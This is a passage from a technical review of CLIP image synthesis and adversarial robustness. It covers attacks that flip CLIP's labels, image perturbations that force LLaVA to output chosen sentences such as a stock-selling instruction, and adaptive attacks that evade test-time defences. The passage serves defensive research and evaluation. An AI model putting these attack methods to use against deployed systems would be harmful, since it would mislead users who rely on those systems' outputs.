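Salvatore and colleagues' search stops as soon as the score reaches the threshold. If a small change is enough to reach it, the result still looks like the starting image.

For standard CIFAR-10 networks, the search changes the starting image only slightly, even when that image is a photograph of another class. If the target is "truck", a photograph of a dog would still look like a dog after the search, even though the network would label it "truck". That image belongs to the network's perceptual manifold for "truck" just as much as the noise-like samples do. So for these networks, the noisy look comes mainly from the starting image.

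This also affects how to read the samples' frequency spectra. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones with a few cycles across the image to very fine ones, and the power spectrum gives the strength of the patterns at each frequency. In photographs, power falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. Static has a flat spectrum, with equal power at all frequencies.

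Salvatore and colleagues found a flat spectrum for samples from standard CIFAR-10 networks, and took it to mean that the perceptual manifold is effectively white noise. But the search starts from images with a flat spectrum and barely changes them, so the samples would have a flat spectrum even if the changes were smooth. The spectrum of the change alone (the final image minus the starting image) would be more informative about the network.

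The paper reports no distances or spectra for CLIP. The full-size CLIP samples have about the same PR as plain static, which suggests that much of the static survives in them too.

### A search at every scale

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, got recognisable pictures out of ViT-B/32, the same version of CLIP, by changing the search. (Fort also worked on the 2026 paper, which doesn't cite this result.) Instead of adjusting the pixels directly, they build the picture from square layers of different sizes, from a single pixel up to 224×224:

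image = ½ + ½ · tanh( Σᵣ resize₂₂₄(Pᵣ) )

Here Pᵣ is the layer that is r pixels wide, and resize₂₂₄ enlarges it to full size. The search works as follows:

1. Enlarge all the layers, add them up, and apply the tanh function, which keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.
2. Make 32 copies of the picture. Shift each one at random by up to 56 pixels in each direction and add random noise to it.
3. Compute each copy's cosine similarity with the prompt, and the gradient of these scores for every value in every layer.
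4. Adjust all the layers together and go back to step 1, for 100 steps in total.

The picture is 336 pixels wide during the search, which leaves room for the shifts, and the final image is the middle 224×224 pixels. Fort and Whitaker usually averaged the gradients of three ViT-B/32 models, OpenAI's and two that other groups trained on different data. They report that this improved the pictures only slightly and that one model is enough.

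The pictures show volcanic eruptions, Cambridge on a winter night and national flags. They are easy to recognise, though not quite realistic. Their power is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the spatial frequency, as in photographs.

The shifts and the noise prevent some of the patterns that a plain search finds. A pattern that raises the score only at one exact position has little effect when each copy is shifted differently, and the noise masks very faint patterns.

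The layers favour broad patterns over fine ones. Suppose that enlarging a layer repeats its values. Each value in the r×r layer then controls a block of (224/r)² pixels, and its gradient is the sum of the gradients in that block. One step through this layer therefore changes each pixel in the block by the block's average gradient times (224/r)². That factor is 1,024 for the 7×7 layer and 1 for the full-size layer. Fine patterns mostly average out within a block, so they are amplified much less than broad ones.

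This may explain the natural spectrum even if CLIP contributes nothing to it. A pattern with k cycles across the picture only fits into layers at least 2k pixels wide. If there is a layer of every width from 1 to 224, the factors for the layers that are wide enough add up to about 224²/(2k). The method therefore multiplies a pattern's strength by an amount proportional to 1/k, and its power by an amount proportional to 1/k², so even a gradient with a flat spectrum would give a picture with the spectrum of a photograph. This rough calculation ignores the tanh and the way the gradient changes during the search, but it makes the spectrum weak evidence that CLIP has learned what natural images look like.

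The images' subject matter is much better evidence. Static filtered to have a natural spectrum looks like clouds rather than a recognizable place such as Cambridge. The layers, shifts and noise contain no information about volcanoes or flags, so it must come from CLIP.

Fort and Whitaker's ablation adds the parts of the method in stages and shows one picture for each of three versions. Adjusting the pixels directly gives a noise-like pattern. Adding the altered copies and the extra models brings in some structure but no coherent scene. Adding the layers gives a recognisable picture. The pictures are convincing as a demonstration, but Fort and Whitaker don't measure how often each version succeeds. Preventing fine detail is probably not enough by itself to avoid noise-like images, since Salvatore and colleagues' 32×32 samples for CLIP still varied in nearly as many directions as static.

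Fort and Whitaker give no similarity scores for their pictures, so it is unclear whether any reach the 0.6 that Salvatore and colleagues require or score closer to the 0.3 of an ordinary photograph. Many of the pictures also had more than one target. For example, the search often included a negative weight on "Optical Character Recognition", because the prompt's text otherwise tended to appear in the picture.

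### Recognisable pictures from a noisy start

Optimisation that starts from random noise can produce images that don't look like noise. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) also began with random noise and maximised the image's cosine similarity with a prompt, mostly using ViT-B/16, a CLIP model with smaller patches. They randomly rotated, shifted, rescaled and recoloured the image at each step, and penalised differences between neighbouring pixels. The image grew from 64 pixels wide to 128 and then 224 over 3,400 steps.

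The images included a panda mixing chemicals and a recognisable Hugh Jackman. To look for gender bias, Kazemi and colleagues used a different CLIP model, ViT-B/32, to label 100 images for each of several prompts as a man or a woman. When the prompt stated the gender, the label matched it more than 99% of the time. The images therefore don't depend only on quirks of the model used for the search, although the two models share much of their training.

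The prompt "A beautiful landscape" repeatedly led to images that a filter flagged as sexually explicit. The words closest to the prompt's vector were ordinary, such as "scenic", but those closest to one flagged image's vector were mostly insults and obscenities. A search can evidently raise an image's score with a prompt while bringing the image even closer to unrelated text.

The choice of CLIP model also affected these pictures. Kazemi and colleagues compared ResNet-50 versions of CLIP trained on 400 million, 15 million and 12 million image-text pairs, and the models trained on the two smaller collections produced poor pictures. They attribute this to the amount of data, but the collections also differ in content. Fort and Whitaker also found that some CLIP models were particularly bad at producing pictures, for no obvious reason.

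CLIP's image vectors retain a lot of visual information. *Unlocking Visual Secrets* (2024) reports reconstructions of 100 ImageNet photographs from ViT-B/32's output vectors, made with the help of a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The reconstructions had a structural similarity of 0.50 with the originals, where 1 means identical. The diffusion model must have supplied some of their natural look, so they are weaker evidence about CLIP than pictures from a search without a generator.

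### What the model contributes

Salvatore and colleagues found that the search they used can produce recognisable images with a different model. They compared samples from CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy.

| Robust accuracy | Recognisable samples | PR of those classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | – |
| 43% | none | – |
| 60% | dog, horse | 307, 289 |
| 71% | horse, dog, deer | 140, 133, 80 |

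The search starts from static in every case, so the difference must come mainly from the networks. Some of the more robust networks needed added noise or momentum for the search to succeed, so the procedure wasn't always identical. More robust networks gave samples with steeper spectra, though none matched those of photographs. Samples from robust ImageNet networks contained recognisable textures and parts of objects.

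A likely reason is that a small change to an image can't make a robust network highly confident. For the networks with the lowest PR, the search covered a squared distance of about 600, which is more than the average squared distance between two random images. Little of the original static can remain at that distance, so the sample mostly reflects what the network responds to.

Salvatore and colleagues take the recognisable animals as a sign that a network's perception aligns with a person's once the dimension is low enough. Their PR figures fit this interpretation, but their two-nearest-neighbour figures don't. They list a dimension of 2,138 for the recognisable dog from the most robust of these networks, and over 2,100 for both recognisable animals from the network with 60% robust accuracy. These are far higher than the bounds of 295 to 470 they give for unrecognisable samples. The high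 figures may be misprints, since the average for the most robust networks is only about 150.

In *CLIPAG*, Ganz and Elad (2023) compared a standard CLIP ViT-B/32 with a version they had fine-tuned on adversarial examples. For each model, they computed the gradient of the cosine similarity between an image and a text. The standard model's gradients looked meaningless and had visible blocks, which they attribute to the vision transformer's design. The fine-tuned model's gradients had shapes related to the text.

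They then tested both models in CLIPDraw, a program that draws a picture for a prompt by adjusting a set of curves. They ran it with and without randomly altered copies of the picture. They scored the drawings by having two other CLIP-style models pick each drawing's prompt from a list of 100, where guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Model used for drawing | Altered copies | ViT-H/14 picks the right prompt | ConvNeXt picks the right prompt |
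|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | no | 1% | 2% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | no | 32% | 19% |
| Standard CLIP | yes | 70% | 31% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | yes | 72% | 52% |

This comparison comes closest to cleanly separating the effects of the model and the search. Changing either one helped a lot, and changing the search helped more. The starting image isn't the whole explanation, because CLIPDraw (top row) draws with curves and has no static to leave behind. A search with standard CLIP can still produce meaningless images even when it can't control individual pixels.

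However, the distinction between the model and the search is somewhat arbitrary. Ganz and Elad also averaged the standard model's gradients over many noisy copies of an image, which made the gradients less blocky and slightly more meaningful. One can describe this averaging as smoothing the model or as improving the search. The noise that Fort and Whitaker add has much the same effect.

Even with the fine-tuned model, producing good pictures from pixels alone required extra techniques. Ganz and Elad started from a simple low-resolution image that already fitted the prompt and used altered copies throughout. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) suggests that the altered copies were needed because the gradients from a single view don't contain enough information for a realistic image. The finished pictures had an average cosine similarity of about 0.37 with their prompts.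 A separate CLIP-style model computed that score, and the model used for the search would probably give a higher one, but the result is some evidence that recognisable pictures may score well below 0.6.

### Whether people really see nothing

Salvatore and colleagues judged by eye that their samples look like noise, but people may be able to recognize more in such images than they notice at first. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 of Nguyen and colleagues' evolved patterns and asked which of two labels a machine had chosen. Participants picked the machine's label over a random one 74% of the time, where chance is 50%.

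Zhou and Firestone also tested eight of the images that look like television static. People saw all eight at once, along with a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and picked the image that best matched the label. About 81% of the participants did better than chance, and people matched each image to its label more often than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Many of these images have a faint object near the centre that is visible on close inspection.

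*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, a later reanalysis with further experiments, found that the agreement between people and networks was weak and varied a lot between participants and images. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of answer options. With better-controlled images and options, agreement fell to near chance.

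The two sets of results are compatible, because a slight resemblance is enough for people to choose an image for "robin" from a set of eight, even if they don't see a robin in it. Zhou and Firestone's results are evidence against calling these images completely meaningless to people, but not against calling them unrecognisable.

People would probably find CLIP's noise-like samples harder to match to their prompts. Nguyen and colleagues averaged AlexNet's confidence over ten crops and mirrored versions of each image, so a pattern had to work in several positions, much as in Fort and Whitaker's method. That may be why a faint object is visible in their images. Salvatore and colleagues' search does not require this. A simple test would be to show people pairs of samples, one from the search for a bedroom and one from the search for random letters, and ask which is the bedroom.

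### A multi-resolution search for random letters

Fort and Whitaker tested only meaningful prompts, and Salvatore and colleagues tested a gibberish string only with the plain search. Running the layered search on "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" would connect the two results, but no one seems to have published such a test. It would need several random strings and several ordinary prompts, many runs of each, and the final cosine similarities. People who don't know the prompts should describe the pictures. The possible outcomes would mean different things:

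- **The same subject keeps appearing for a string.** The string has a meaning for CLIP, presumably from its fragments, and is a poor control.
- **The pictures contain written letters.** This would be a correct match in a way, since CLIP associates text with pictures of that text. It is quite likely, given that Fort and Whitaker had to suppress writing for ordinary prompts, so the test should include runs with and without that penalty.
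- **Recognisable scenes appear, but different ones each time.** The search would then tend to produce natural-looking scenes whatever the prompt, and a recognisable bedroom would be weaker evidence of what CLIP associates with "bedroom".
- **The strings give only textures, while "a photo of a bedroom" gives bedrooms.** CLIP would then distinguish meaningful prompts from meaningless ones in a way that the plain search hides.

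The images' scores matter as much as their appearance. If bedrooms reach 0.6 and the textures for random letters don't, the two perceptual manifolds differ in a way that the dimension estimates missed. If both reach 0.6, each manifold contains smooth images as well as noise. If neither does, a score of 0.6 may require patterns that people can't recognise. A set defined by that threshold would then leave out the images that best show what CLIP has learned about bedrooms.

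Noise-like images would still exist even if there were a perfect picture of a bedroom that scored 0.6. Fort and Whitaker describe the images that match a given vector as a mixture of interpretable pictures and noise-like patterns. Their method can find the interpretable ones, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

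## How robust CLIP is, with and without defences

The searches for noise-like images could change every pixel value by any amount. Attacks on photographs must keep their changes within a small perturbation budget, but they nearly always succeed against the original CLIP. Training on attacked images makes CLIP-style models considerably more robust. Another defence takes less compute because it leaves the model unchanged and processes each image before classifying it, but much of the evidence for it comes from tests in which the attacker didn't know about this step.

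### Attacks on the original model

In January 2021, a week after OpenAI released CLIP, *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* (Fort) tested the model as a zero-shot classifier for CIFAR-10. CLIP labelled 87.4% of the test images correctly. Fort then picked a wrong label for an image and changed the pixels step by step to raise that label's softmax probability. The probability typically passed 90% in fewer than 100 steps, and the image still looked much the same to a person. The post shows that these attacks are easy, but it gives no perturbation budget, so it doesn't establish how small a change they need.

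Fort also tried the altered images with new lists of prompts. CLIP labelled an aeroplane altered to match "frog" as a "toad" when the list contained synonyms. Another aeroplane, altered to match "deer", also matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers". The effect was much weaker for loose descriptions than for synonyms. Fort gives examples of both but no success rates.

This transfer makes it unlikely that the attack exploits a quirk of one particular label. Fort also takes it as support for the stronger claim that the altered image looks like the broad concept to the model. But the attack moves the image's vector towards the vector for "frog", relative to the other labels. If the text encoder places "toad" close to "frog", as it should, the same move also raises the cosine with "toad". The transfer may therefore mostly reflect how CLIP arranges words, rather than anything the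 altered aeroplane shares with frogs.

Comparing the altered image with photographs of frogs would be a better test. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) made a related comparison in *Beyond False Stability* and found that the vectors of attacked photographs are unusually far from those of ordinary photographs. Their result, which isn't specific to frogs, suggests that an attacked image can match a label's text without resembling the photographs that normally match it.

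In *Pixels still beat text*, published two months after the first post, Fort pasted stickers with handwritten labels onto the CIFAR-10 images. With the correct label on each image, CLIP classified all 10,000 correctly, but small changes to the pixels could make it choose almost any other label. Attacks with the same budget often failed when they could change only the pixels inside the sticker, perhaps because it covered so little of the image.

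Later studies used fixed budgets. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) tested CLIP on 16 datasets with ten-step projected gradient attacks. CLIP's average accuracy was 61.5% on unaltered images, 2.7% at a budget of 1/255 and 0.09% at 4/255. A change of 1/255 is the smallest an ordinary image file can record. Schlarmann and colleagues used a stronger attack on ViT-L/14, a larger version of CLIP, and its average accuracy over 13 datasets fell from 73.1% to zero at 2/255.

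### Natural shifts and random noise

CLIP is known for being robust to natural shifts, which are changes in the kind of image, such as from photographs to drawings, that nobody has optimised against the model. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested a ViT-L/14 version of CLIP on ImageNet and five variants of it, including drawings, artworks and unusually difficult photographs. The model scored 77% on ImageNet and between 61% and 89% on the variants, but 0% on all six under attack at 4/255.

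Random noise does little harm either. When Xing and colleagues added an independent random change of up to 4/255 to every pixel value, CLIP's average accuracy stayed at about 61.6%. Changes of at most 1/255, optimised by an attacker, reduced it to 2.7%. So almost all small changes to a photograph are harmless, and the attack works by finding the rare harmful ones.

### Adversarial fine-tuning

The usual defence is adversarial training. At each step, researchers attack the current model and then train it to handle the attacked images correctly. Training CLIP from scratch this way takes a lot of compute, so most researchers use adversarial training only to fine-tune the finished model.

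Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced a method called TeCoA, which uses labelled photographs. As Schlarmann and colleagues write it, the loss for a photograph x with the correct label y is

L(x, y) = max −log( exp(cos(z, t_y)) / Σₖ exp(cos(z, tₖ)) )

The maximum is over all images z within the budget ε of x, and a projected gradient attack approximates it. The loss inside the maximum is the usual classification loss, which is high when the softmax gives the correct prompt t_y a low probability. Training adjusts the image encoder to reduce this worst-case loss, while the text vectors stay fixed. Mao and colleagues report an average gain of over 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets, so the robustness carries over to labels that the fine-tuning didn't use.

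Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses in TeCoA. The only text it uses is the ImageNet labels, so it can distort how images match any other text. It also depends only on cosines, which ignore the length of the image vector. Length doesn't matter for zero-shot classification, but LLaVA and similar models use the vector with its length, so an encoder that changes the length can disrupt them.

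Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. With f for the encoder in training and f₀ for the original one, its loss is

L(x) = max ‖f(z) − f₀(x)‖²

where z again ranges over all images within the budget. The new encoder has to give every slightly altered version of a photograph nearly the same vector that the original CLIP gave the unaltered one. Since the photograph itself is one of the permitted images, its own vector also has to stay close to the original.

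Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this protects the match with text. The cosine between an image and any prompt, including a gibberish one, changes by at most 2‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖ / ‖f₀(x)‖. The guarantee is rather loose in practice. If the best prompt's cosine is 0.055 higher than the next one's, as in OpenAI's diagram example, the bound guarantees that it remains the best match only if the image's vector moves by less than about 1.4% of its length.

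Both methods fine-tuned ViT-L/14 on ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the computation of the original training. Each method has one version trained at a budget of 2/255 and one at 4/255. The averages in the table are over 13 datasets not used in the fine-tuning.

| Model | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet at 4/255 | Average, unaltered | Average at 2/255 | Average at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
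| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA does best on ImageNet because it was trained on ImageNet's labels. Both versions of TeCoA beat the original CLIP on unaltered ImageNet photographs, though one only barely. On the other datasets, FARE loses much less of CLIP's accuracy on unaltered images. On photographs of car models, for example, the original CLIP scores 77.9%, FARE 63.8% and TeCoA 37.9%, with both methods trained at 4/255.

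FARE's small lead in the last column is weak evidence that it is more robust than TeCoA. In PCAM, one of the 13 datasets, the model has to say whether a tissue sample contains cancer, so it can get about 50% by always giving the same answer. The FARE model trained at 4/255 scores 50.0% on the unaltered PCAM images and 50.2% at both attack budgets, which suggests that it does this. Without PCAM, the averages at 4/255 are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA. FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is its accuracy on unaltered images.

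Both methods also weaken CLIP's robustness to natural shifts, even though they improve its robustness to attacks. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, Wang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 70.8% for the original ViT-L/14, 23.7% for FARE and 19.8% for TeCoA. Both fine-tuned models were trained at 4/255, and the test images were not attacked.

Progress in fine-tuning since then has been modest. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) compares several methods under AutoAttack on 15 datasets. TeCoA averages 37.6%, FARE 37.2% and the paper's best new model 43.9%. The test must have been fairly mild, because undefended CLIP still got 16% of images right on STL-10, an easy ten-class dataset, compared with 0.2% at 4/255 in Xing and colleagues' tests.

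### Adversarial training from the start

Wang and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on a dataset as narrow as ImageNet causes much of the lost accuracy, so they trained a new model, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from the start. They used about a billion image-text pairs from the web. In each batch, the attack changes the images so that they match the wrong captions, and the model learns to match them with the right ones.

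Wang and colleagues say that adversarial training often takes five to ten times more computation, because each training step includes several attack steps. They reduced the computation by training mostly on small images. The model processed about 5.1 billion samples at 112×112 pixels, then 512 million at 224×224 and 128 million at 336×336. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

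The table gives their results for unaltered images and for images attacked at 4/255. It uses the TeCoA and FARE models trained at 4/255. The figures differ slightly from those above because Wang and colleagues attacked a different random sample of images.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet, attacked | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-A, attacked | Stanford Cars | Stanford Cars, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
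| Original CLIP (336×336) | 76.6% | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 79.4% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 19.8% | 3.0% | 37.8% | 8.5% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 23.7% | 2.6% | 63.8% | 12.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 46.1% | 21.6% | 91.7% | 88.0% |

The attack lowers ΔCLIP's accuracy on cars by less than four percentage points, even though many of the labels are similar-looking models of car. ΔCLIP is less robust on some other datasets. Its accuracy falls from 95.1% to 68.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 37.8% to 5.0% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images.

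It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from adversarial training at this scale, because ΔCLIP is also larger than the fine-tuned models, takes larger images, and learned from different data, half of it with machine-written captions. Larger images allow the attacker a greater total distance for the same budget per pixel value. At 4/255, the squared distance can reach 83 for a 336×336 image, which has 338,688 pixel values, compared with 37 at 224×224. Still, none of these differences is likely to produce robustness by itself, since larger versions of CLIP trained normally score zero.

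### Robust encoders inside LLaVA

LLaVA gets all its visual information from CLIP, so a robust encoder should also protect LLaVA. Wang and colleagues tested this by building LLaVA with several encoders and attacking its image descriptions and answers to questions about images. They scored descriptions with CIDEr, which measures similarity to descriptions written by people and can exceed 100. The last row shows a version of LLaVA that they also trained on attacked images, at 8/255.

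| Image encoder | Descriptions, unaltered | Descriptions at 4/255 | Answers, unaltered | Answers at 4/255 | Answers at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 94.0 | 41.1 | 61.8% | 31.3% | 22.4% |
| FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 | 100.1 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP, with LLaVA also trained on attacks | 108.6 | 95.4 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

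The extra training of LLaVA helps only against attacks with the larger perturbation budget, and it slightly reduces accuracy on unaltered images. When Wang and colleagues tried it with the original CLIP encoder, the training collapsed, so it seems to need an encoder that is already robust.

An attacker may also want LLaVA to produce one particular sentence, such as an instruction to sell stocks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target texts on 25 images each. All 150 attacks succeeded when LLaVA used the original CLIP, even at 2/255, but none succeeded at 2/255 or 4/255 when it used a CLIP trained with TeCoA or FARE at 4/255. They ran each attack for 10,000 steps and note that 500 steps were much less effective, so a 500-step test would have made the original model look safer than it is.

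Protection at 4/255 doesn't extend to much larger changes. At 16/255, where the changes are easier to see, Wang and colleagues' attacks succeeded in 65% of cases with FARE, 27% with TeCoA and 3% with the version of LLaVA that they had trained on attacks at 8/255. TeCoA's lower rate than FARE's may not make it the better defence. Wang and colleagues suspect that LLaVA relies less on the image when TeCoA is the encoder, which would make LLaVA harder to steer by altering the image. With TeCoA, LLaVA's descriptions of mildly attacked images were the worst of all the robust versions.

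Some of the images used to attack their most robust LLaVA models contained parts of the target sentence as visible text. To change these models' output, the attack apparently had to add something a person could also recognise, much as searches on robust classifiers sometimes produce recognisable animals.

Replacing the encoder also blocks attacks prepared on a different model. Schlarmann and colleagues altered images to attack OpenFlamingo, which uses the same version of CLIP as LLaVA, and then showed them to LLaVA. LLaVA's description score was 25.5 with the original CLIP and 108.8 with FARE. This matters because anyone can download the original CLIP and use it to attack other systems that contain it.

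However, the fine-tuned encoders make LLaVA less reliable on ordinary images. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests on POPE, which checks whether a model reports objects that aren't there, LLaVA scored 84.5 with the original CLIP, 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA (both trained at 4/255). Wang and colleagues found almost no loss with ΔCLIP, which scored 84.8 against 85.9 for the original in their own tests.

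### Defences added at test time

Test-time defences alter an image, or its vector, before classification and leave CLIP's weights unchanged. They are attractive because they need no training and can in principle leave clean images alone, though this requires telling clean images from attacked ones.

Xing and colleagues found a difference that looked useful. They add random noise n to an image and measure how far its vector moves, relative to the vector's length:

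τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

With weak noise, up to about 4/255, attacked images had a lower τ than clean ones. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability" and picture the attacked image as trapped in a bad region of CLIP's vector space. Their defence tries to push it out:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 and compute τ.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, assume that the image is clean and classify it with the noise still in it.
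3. Otherwise, take two gradient steps that move the image's vector as far as possible from where it started, while keeping the change to each pixel value within 4/255. (Against attacks at 4/255, they use five steps.)
4. Average the noise and the changes after each step, giving later steps more weight, then add the result to the image and classify it.

This counterattack raised average accuracy from 2.7% to 39.2% at 1/255, and from 0.09% to 20.6% at 4/255. On unaltered images, the two-step version lowered average accuracy by only 1.8 points, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.7% to 49.4%. A gain of over ten points on EuroSAT, which random noise alone produced, partly offset that loss in the average. With five steps, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs fell to 34.0%.

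Xing and colleagues' mathematical explanation for false stability is not very convincing. They argue that an attacked image is sensitive mainly along the direction of the attack, and that random noise has only a tiny component in any one direction. But random noise also has only a tiny component along a clean image's most sensitive direction. For attacked images to be more stable than clean ones, CLIP would have to be less sensitive around them overall, and they assume this without showing it.

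The comparison with fine-tuning also gives the counterattack an advantage. At 1/255, Xing and colleagues report 26.5% for TeCoA and 20.0% for FARE, well below the counterattack's 39.2%. But they fine-tuned these models on TinyImageNet, a small dataset of low-resolution images. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) fine-tuned TeCoA on the full ImageNet, and the model averaged 56.1% on unaltered images and 38.6% under attack, on a similar but not identical set of tests. More importantly, the attacker had full access to the fine-tuned models but didn't know about the counterattack.

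Malik and colleagues repeated the noise measurement with much stronger noise. They found that attacked images, which are slightly more stable than clean ones under weak noise, are far less stable under strong noise. Xing and colleagues had already noticed that attacked images move disproportionately far once the noise is strong enough, but built their defence on the weak-noise difference. The strong-noise difference is larger, so it separates attacked from clean images better. It appears with uniform and Gaussian noise, with changes of colour and geometry, and at attack budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, but largely disappears in adversarially trained models.

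Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise of up to 48/255 to attacked images also restores a good deal of accuracy, while noise of up to 4/255 restores almost none. For a 224×224 image, the stronger noise moves the image by a squared distance of about 1,780 on average, compared with at most 37 for an attack at 4/255. CLIP often gives the right label again even though the noise takes the image much further from the original photograph than the attack did. The attack seems to depend on a precise arrangement of pixel values that the noise destroys.

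Their drift-gated method adds strong noise to each image and checks how far its vector moves. If the vector moves a long way, the method applies an existing defence, and otherwise it classifies the image normally. The existing defences include Xing and colleagues' counterattack, which changes the image's pixels, and AOM, which instead moves the image's vector towards the average vector of many noisy copies.

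Malik and colleagues average a model's accuracy on clean and attacked images. Across eight datasets at 4/255, gating raised this average from 65.7% to 71.4% for the counterattack and from 68.4% to 73.2% for AOM. The gain was larger, from 56.1% to 66.2%, on ImageNet and four variants, where the counterattack damages clean images most.

### Attackers who know the defence

Someone who wants to break a defended system will attack the whole system, not just the CLIP model inside it. For fine-tuned models such as TeCoA, FARE and ΔCLIP, a standard attack already does this, because the defence is in the weights. A test-time defence adds a step at inference, so the attacker has to include that step when computing the gradient.

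Xing and colleagues derive an attack that includes one step of the counterattack in its objective. They say this attack may break the defence, but they don't report accuracy under it. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, the attacks maximise either CLIP's classification error or the change in its visual features. Neither objective takes the noise test into account, so high accuracy against these attacks isn't evidence that the method would withstand an attacker who knows about the test.

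Two other defences use similar differences between clean and attacked images. *FPT-Noise* (2025) separates the two by how quickly their features change at different noise levels, and reports an increase in accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.07% to 56.86%. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) relies on attacked images being sensitive to their medium and high spatial frequencies, and reports a gain of 18.1% against AutoAttack. An AutoAttack result is strong evidence for a defence only if the attack ran against the whole defended system, and even then a random step in the defence can make the attack's gradients unreliable.

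*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested six recent test-time defences for CLIP and found that they "fail under basic adaptive attacks", meaning attacks designed with the defence in mind. According to the paper, the defences are weak because they all assume that some measurement will reliably distinguish attacked images from clean ones. The paper's attack searches for images that CLIP gets wrong and that also look clean by that measurement.

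The counterattack and the drift-gated method both make this assumption. An attacker could try to defeat the counterattack by looking for an image that CLIP misclassifies and that has a τ above 0.2. Defeating drift gating would require an image that stays misclassified under strong noise, which the attacker could look for by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. If the search succeeds, drift gating classifies the image normally and gives no protection. The extra condition probably makes the search harder, so these defences may retain some value, but the published gains are a poor guide to how much.

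The counterattack has limits even against attacks that weren't designed to defeat it. In *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, Kim and Um (2026) describe it as fragile under strong attacks because it starts from the corrupted image and its cut-off can't adjust to the severity of the corruption. They propose using several views of the image instead.

Test-time defences can also run on top of fine-tuned models. Xing and colleagues found that adding the counterattack raised FARE's accuracy at 1/255 from 20.0% to 33.9%, but TeCoA's only from 26.5% to 29.1%. They also found that fine-tuning makes the encoder far less sensitive to small pixel changes, which protects it from attacks but also weakens the counterattack. Here too, the attacker knew the weights but not the counterattack.

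### Changes to the text

Most of these defences protect only against changes to the image. TeCoA and FARE fine-tune only the image encoder, so a spelling mistake changes a prompt's vector by exactly as much as it does in the original CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues list the language side as a limitation of their work. Wang and colleagues trained ΔCLIP's text encoder on unaltered captions and then froze it.

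Unlike a small change to pixels, a small change to text can be a large change to the encoder's input, because changing one letter of a common word can make the tokeniser replace a single token with several rare fragments. Gradients are as awkward to use here as in the search for token strings, but the attacker doesn't really need them. A prompt with 20 letters has only 500 versions with one letter replaced, and a computer can score all of them quickly.

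How much this matters depends on who writes the prompts. In zero-shot classification, the operator usually writes them and can check the spelling. In image search or image generation, the user writes them, so an attacker could too.

Text prompts can also help defend CLIP against attacks on images. Xing and colleagues describe adversarial prompt tuning, which leaves both encoders unchanged. It adds extra tokens to each prompt and adjusts the tokens' vectors until the prompts match attacked images correctly. One version assumes that the attacker has the model but not the tuned prompts, so its protection depends partly on keeping those prompts secret.

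## Does a large set of accepted images explain adversarial examples?

Attacks that barely change a photograph defeat undefended CLIP almost every time. Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric reason for this weakness, which they think applies to neural networks in general. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A network's perceptual manifold for a label extends in nearly all the directions of image space.
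2. A set that extends in so many directions lies close to every image.
3. A small change to a photograph is therefore enough to move it into the set for a wrong label.
4. Networks that resist attacks have perceptual manifolds that extend in fewer directions and lie further away.

They conclude that no network can be fully robust unless its perceptual manifolds have roughly as few dimensions as natural photographs do.

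### The number of directions

The topological dimension is at its maximum for both fragile and robust networks, so it can't explain the difference between them. The participation ratio (PR) differs, but for fragile networks it mostly reflects the static that each search starts from.

As further evidence, an appendix to the paper plots the variances of the samples for the CIFAR-10 class "truck" along all 3,072 directions. For standard networks, the variances cluster tightly around 0.1, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, in every direction for untouched static.

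### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model to support the inference from the accepted set's dimension to its distance from an image. The accepted set is a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid in the D-dimensional space of images. Its centre and the image to be attacked are random points in the cube of possible images.

Along every axis, the squared difference between two such points averages 1/6. The squared distance from the image to the ellipsoid has two parts:

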